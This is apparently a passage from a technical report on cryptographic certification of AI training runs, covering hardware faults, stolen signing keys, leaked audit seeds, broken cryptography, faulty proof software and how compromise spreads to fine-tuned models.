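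The difference matters a lot to an honest trainer. Suppose the verifier checks 1,000 steps of a 100,000-step run and requires exact results. If each fault falls in a different step and makes that step's check fail, the odds are as follows.

| Faulty steps | Chance that an honest run passes |
|---|---|
| 6 | 94% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 0.0043% |

The last figure equals the chance of missing a trainer who deliberately falsifies 1 per cent of the steps, because an exact check cannot distinguish the two runs.

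So suppose the verifier accepts up to 20 failures in 1,000 checks. An honest run with 1,000 faulty steps would fail about ten checks on average and pass 99.8 per cent of the time. But a trainer with the same hardware could falsify another 500 steps and still pass about 92 per cent of the time.

The statistical tests that Peigné and colleagues hope for would rely on real faults being random or having known causes, such as heat or a failing row of memory. *LLM-PRISM* offers some support for this assumption, because heavy training loads can expose defects in marginal chips that passed factory tests. Errors from such a chip might cluster on one machine, and the trainer could rerun the affected steps on another. However, *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* describes the error patterns of data-centre GPUs as underexplored, and a trainer that knew these patterns could imitate them.

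Kaizen's trainer would discover a faulty step when it could not produce a valid proof, and could recompute the step before going on. In Verde, two honest trainers may suffer faults at different steps. The referee looks for the first step where they disagree and rules against the trainer who got it wrong, so it may accept the other trainer's model, which contains a later fault.

Ordinary breakdowns are a further difficulty for Training Witnesses. The six interruptions at Meta were 1.4 per cent of the unexpected interruptions, which implies a total of roughly 430 in 54 days. If the verifier counted every interrupted run as a failed attempt, no honest trainer could finish a run of that size. The trainer would need to be allowed to resume from a committed state, under a rule that stops it from discarding a false update that the draw has just selected.

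## What remains certified when a starting value, key or checker is compromised

Every figure for the chance of catching a false step depends on three assumptions: the starting weights are sound, the signing keys and audit seed are secret, and the checking software has no exploitable flaw. A large model may stay in use for years, and one of these assumptions could fail in that time. The certificate then usually supports a narrower claim, and the verifier has to work out what that claim is.

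### Conditional certificates

Suppose something goes wrong at step j but every later link is valid. The later links establish only that

Sₙ = f(… f(f(Sⱼ, dⱼ₊₁), dⱼ₊₂) …, dₙ).

This certificate is conditional: the final model follows from the state at step j, so it is right if Sⱼ is right. In the toy run where the trainer cheated at step 2, the last two links show that a weight of 12 and the batches 6 and 3 lead to a weight of 6, but they give no evidence that the 12 is correct.

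Links before step j stay certified if something unaffected by the compromise had already fixed their records. For example, if the verifier saved the hash of record 1 during the run, the move from 16 to 12 stays certified whatever happens later. But if the only protection was a signature and a thief now has the key, the thief can rewrite record 1 too.

A false link also takes far more work to repair than a doubtful one. If the verifier replays a doubtful link and finds it valid, the whole chain is sound again, because nothing else was in question. If the link is false, the trainer has to recompute every later step. Correcting step 2 of the toy run changes the weight from 12 to 8, so the trainer must redo steps 3 and 4, even though it had computed both correctly from the wrong weight.

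Single proofs are conditional in the same way. Peigné and colleagues note that the simplest step proof in their blueprint assumes the hashes of its inputs are correct, so it passes even if the trainer made those inputs up. The verifier detects the fraud only by comparing the hashes with the output of the preceding step. A proof can instead start N layers earlier and check every hash on the way, which takes roughly N times as much work.

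### A bad starting model

A bad starting model passes every later check because no link in the chain covers it. Liu and Sharma make no claims about the starting weights so that Training Witnesses can handle fine-tuning. They explicitly assume that the trainer cannot hide unlimited undeclared information in those weights, since the verifier also has the starting state and can inspect it, but they offer no proof or numerical limit.

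This is a strong assumption, because a starting model has ample room to store a benchmark. At two bytes per weight, the paper's largest model takes up about 4 gigabytes, while a benchmark of 1,000 questions of 500 characters each takes up half a megabyte. Inspecting the weights would reveal little. The verifier can run the benchmark on the starting model to see whether it already scores suspiciously well, but this test would probably miss a backdoor.

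If a run starts from random weights, the verifier can regenerate them from a committed seed, which is a much stronger check than a statistical test of their distribution. Peigné and colleagues say that their blueprint would need public rules for drawing the random numbers, converting them to the right precision and storing them in a fixed order. Without these rules, an honest trainer and verifier could get different hashes from the same seed.

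If the starting model lacks a certificate, its developer may be able to supply one later, and the verifier can join it to the existing chain without repeating any later training. If the starting model turns out to be bad, every later step has to be rerun from a better one.

### Stolen signing keys

In Training Witnesses, someone who steals the one-time key for record j can derive all the later keys and sign their own records from j onwards. The records before j remain certified, provided the attestor erased its old keys.

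A stolen key could also let a trainer cheat without forging a signature, because the secret that makes the replay draws unpredictable depends on the same series of keys. A trainer with the current key could probably predict each draw and adjust a false update until it was not selected for replay. The genuine attestor would then sign the record. If this reading of the design is right, the theft invalidates the sampling figures as well as the signatures for every later record.

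The series cannot recover from a stolen key, because each key depends only on the one before. If the attestor mixed new random data into every key, a thief who got only one key could not compute the later keys in the real series. The thief could still start a rival branch, but a verifier who had received the real records during the run would notice it.

The stable root key is even more valuable to a thief, who can use it to open new sessions and write whole tapes, with any date, for runs that never took place. The verifier then has to doubt every certificate under that key, including those from before the theft, because a forged tape with an old date looks like a real one. The verifier can still accept an honest tape if an outside service time-stamped it before the theft, or if the verifier received it during the run under a registered nonce.

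The blueprint also depends on other keys, including the one the verifier uses to sign the terminal anchor before revealing the audit seed. A trainer that stole that key could wait for the seed, rewrite the chain so that the false steps fell outside the sample, and sign the new anchor itself. The verifier can prevent this by keeping a copy of the anchor it signed.

The network devices compute their traffic tags with a secret key that stays the same for the whole run. The key protects the trainer's privacy, since without it the verifier could guess at the traffic and test each guess. Peigné and colleagues leave open what happens if an attacker compromises a device, and how to replace or revoke its keys. The tags are the chain's only link to the physical cluster. Anyone who could pass off tags for traffic that never crossed the network would break that link, and no proof about the arithmetic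 would reveal the forgery.

### An audit seed that leaks

If the trainer learns the audit seed early, the verifier can no longer conclude anything about the steps outside the sample. With 1,000 checks in a million-step run, only 0.1 per cent of the steps remain certified.

A leaked seed affects only records that the trainer had not yet published. Suppose the seed leaks at step 600,000, and 1 per cent of the earlier steps are false. About 600 of the 1,000 checks fall in that part of the run, so the chance that they all miss the false steps is still 0.24 per cent. The verifier has no such figure for the last 400,000 steps. If the run used a separate seed for each window of steps, a leak would affect only that seed's window.

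A faulty commitment to the seed can do similar damage. If it fails to hide the seed, the effect is the same as if the seed had leaked. If it fails to bind the verifier, a corrupt verifier could choose a seed that suits a friendly trainer.

After a leak, the verifier can draw a new sample from the finished chain if the trainer can still produce the records, but any failure in the first sample still counts. The new seed should come from a public source of randomness so that neither side can choose it.

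### Checkpoints that the trainer cannot produce

Drawing a replacement for a sampled checkpoint that the trainer has lost would ruin the audit. A trainer that falsified 1 per cent of its steps would expect about ten of them in a sample of 1,000. It could claim that disk failures had destroyed those records and pass every time. The blueprint therefore counts a missing record as a failure, along with a late proof, a failed replay or a decision to abandon the audit after seeing the sample.

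This rule can penalise honest trainers who don't keep good backups. If a trainer loses each checkpoint with a probability of 1 in 10,000, it has about a 10 per cent chance of failing an audit of 1,000 steps. Keeping a second copy of each checkpoint, lost independently with the same probability, lowers the chance of failing to about 1 in 100,000.

To rebuild a lost record by exact replay from an earlier checkpoint, the trainer must have kept the optimizer state, the position in the data, the state of every random component, and the details of how the GPUs rounded and ordered their sums.

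### Weakened cryptography

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about a threat to many kinds of certificate at once. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the post-quantum standards, which are newer algorithms designed to resist quantum computers.

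How much a weakness would harm a training certificate depends on which algorithm it affects.

| What fails | What an attacker could do | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| Signature scheme | Sign anything, as if every key had leaked | Records whose hashes someone else already held |
| Hash function | Prepare two checkpoints with one hash, commit to one and reveal the other | Records from before anyone could find such pairs |
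| Commitment used in proofs | Prove false statements | Replays, and proofs with a reliable earlier date |
| Encryption | Read old messages and files | The records' integrity, but not their secrecy |

Because the discovery is secret, a verifier does not know whether it affects the algorithms behind an old certificate, or from what date someone could have exploited them. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, reported that the US National Security Agency had told operators of sensitive systems to remove several unapproved methods, including some widely used to sign software. The agency did not say in its guidance that anyone had broken them.

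The replacements may have weaknesses too. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, though no system in use was affected. Later research by the company lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, the mathematics behind some of the new standards. NIST (2026), the US agency that sets those standards, assessed the company's results and said it remained confident in the standards.

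Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, judged readiness by agility more than by confidence in any one algorithm. For a training certificate, agility means being able to change algorithms without losing the history. A trainer could also sign each record with two schemes based on different mathematics, so that a forger would have to break both.

### Renewing old records

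A verifier can preserve an old record by having it time-stamped again under a newer algorithm before the old algorithm fails. Bayer, Haber and Stornetta described this in 1992, in the paper that introduced trees into time-stamping. Suppose a service certified a checkpoint in 2026 with an old hash function, and in 2027 the trainer submits the checkpoint and its certificate together to a service that uses a newer function. If someone breaks the old function in 2030, the new certificate still shows that both items existed in 2027, when nobody could have forged the old certificate, so the 2026 date remains valid.

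The trainer has to hash the checkpoint itself again, because hashing only the old hash would leave the old weakness in place. In the toy chain, record 2 has a batch of 4, a weight of 8 and the hash 792, but a batch of 11 and a weight of −3 give 792 too. Suppose the trainer renews the record with the rule

new hash = (41 × previous hash + 13 × batch + 9 × weight) mod 1000.

With 316 as the previous hash, the real record gives 80 and the false one gives 72. A verifier who has both 792 and 80 can reject the false record, but a new hash of the number 792 alone would match either record.

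The verifier does not have to trust the trainer to renew the right data, because any checkpoint the trainer later reveals must match both the old hash and the new one. If the trainer renewed a different checkpoint while the old function was still secure, that checkpoint would not match the old hash.

Hashing the blueprint's 81-terabyte store would take a manageable amount of computing. Peigné and colleagues put SHA-256 at about 1.9 processor cycles per byte on Intel chips with built-in support for it, so one three-gigahertz core could hash the store in about 14 hours if the disks could supply the data fast enough. Deleted checkpoints are a bigger problem because the trainer cannot hash data it no longer has. For those steps, the verifier can renew only the old hashes and its own signed report of what it checked at the time.

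Renewal cannot restore secrecy. In Proof-of-Learning, the trainer publishes its record encrypted with the verifier's public key, so anyone can save a copy now and read it if the encryption fails later. According to Matishak and Martin, the National Security Agency says adversaries are already collecting encrypted data for this purpose.

### Faulty proof software

Sound cryptography does not help if the software implementing it is flawed, as happened with Nova, a system for recursive proofs. Nova's published security proof covered a design with one elliptic curve, the mathematical structure on which its commitments depend, but the programmers used two curves to make it faster. In 2023, Nguyen, Boneh and Setty showed that this version could accept false proofs. They forged a proof that passed verification for a calculation too long for any computer to have carried out. They then repaired the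 design and proved the new version secure.

After such a discovery, an old proof is no longer evidence, even if an honest trainer made it. Running the old check again doesn't help, because a forged proof might also pass it.

Recursion makes recovery harder. If the trainer installs the repaired software after step j, the next proof can certify only that the old software accepted everything up to j, so the verifier has a conditional certificate that starts from Sⱼ. To certify the first j steps, the trainer has to prove them again. At Kaizen's speed, that would take another three and a half years for 100,000 steps.

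Recovery would be easier under the blueprint because its commitments do not depend on its proofs. If the proof system accepted false statements, the published error bound would exceed 1 and guarantee nothing. But the verifier would still have the signed chain and a sample drawn after the trainer had fixed its records. If the trainer had kept the data, it could prove the same sampled steps again with repaired software, which would take about as much work as the original proofs.

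The blueprint needs a program to convert ordinary training code into its private specification. According to Peigné and colleagues, a bug in this converter could make an honest trainer fail verification but could not make a dishonest one pass, because the verifier checks the computation against the committed specification, regardless of how the trainer produced that specification.

### A key stolen at step 640,500

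Suppose a run has 1,000,000 steps, and the trainer signs every record with one-time keys like those in Training Witnesses. Every 10,000 steps, an outside service time-stamps the latest record. Just after record 640,500, someone steals the current signing key, and the verifier finds out only after the run ends.

| Steps | What fixes the records | What the verifier should do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 640,000 | The time-stamp at step 640,000 | Accept them, with the checks already made |
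| 640,001 to 640,500 | One-time keys that the thief cannot recover | Accept them if the old keys were erased; otherwise replay 500 steps |
| 640,501 to 1,000,000 | Later time-stamps, but no trustworthy signature | Replay them or ask for new proofs |

The time-stamp at step 640,000 shows that the thief did not alter the records of the first 640,000 steps, so earlier replays and samples still count as evidence. It does not show that those steps were correct. If the trainer had used a single signing key for the whole run, the thief could have rewritten the next 500 records as well.

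The later time-stamps still help. The one at step 650,000 shows what the records contained at that point, so nobody can have changed them afterwards. But it does not show who wrote them or whether the replays they list took place.

To restore the certificate in full, the verifier needs valid evidence for the last 359,500 steps. If it starts from a checkpoint at step 640,000, it must replay 360,000 steps, or 36 per cent of the run. At ten seconds per step, that would take almost 42 days on a cluster like the original. If the trainer also kept a checkpoint at every later time-stamp, the verifier could split the work into 36 segments and replay them in parallel. Each segment gives a conditional certificate, and together they cover the whole stretch if each segment ends in exactly the state where the next begins.

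A new random sample from those steps would take much less work, but it would restore only a probability of detection. If the trainer kept no full checkpoints after step 640,000, there is nothing to sample, and it would have to retrain from that step, or from an earlier checkpoint if it has none there.

Knowing when the theft happened matters as much as the number of time-stamps. If investigators can establish only that the thief had access sometime after step 605,000, the last safe time-stamp is the one at step 600,000, and the number of steps in doubt grows to 400,000. If the trainer had noticed the theft early, at step 700,000, it could have gone back to step 640,000, opened a new session with a new key, and repeated only 60,000 steps.

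### Models built on the result

Suppose three companies have already fine-tuned the finished model, and each has a valid certificate for its run. Those certificates remain valid because each shows only that the company's model came from this base model by the declared fine-tuning. None of them shows that the model descends from the declared pre-training run until the verifier settles the last 359,500 steps.

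If an exact replay reproduces the base model, all three certificates hold in full again, and the companies don't need to do anything. If it produces a different model, the companies have built on a model that nobody can certify. They can fine-tune the corrected model instead or tell their users that their model's origin is in doubt. More fine-tuning of the old model would not help, because a longer chain of valid links still starts from the same bad state. A company that had started from the checkpoint at step 600,000 would not be affected.

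If pre-training is not verifiable, no claim about the finished model as a whole is either, such as a claim that no part of its training used a certain dataset. But a conditional certificate can still show what a company added during fine-tuning, which may be all a regulator wants to know. Peigné and colleagues' claim that nothing downstream is verifiable unless pre-training is verifiable is therefore too strong as a general rule.

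A model can also inherit a fault from sources other than its base. In some kinds of reinforcement learning, a second model scores the answers, and a frozen copy of an earlier model limits how far the new model can drift from it. The blueprint's planned extension would put references to both in the new model's specification. If the scoring model's certificate failed, any model trained on its scores would also be in doubt, even if that model's own base was sound.

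Since each certificate contains the hashes of the models it depends on, anyone could find a compromised model's descendants by searching a public register of certificates for its hash. The search would miss models whose developers never published a certificate, and models that learned from the compromised model's outputs without using its weights.
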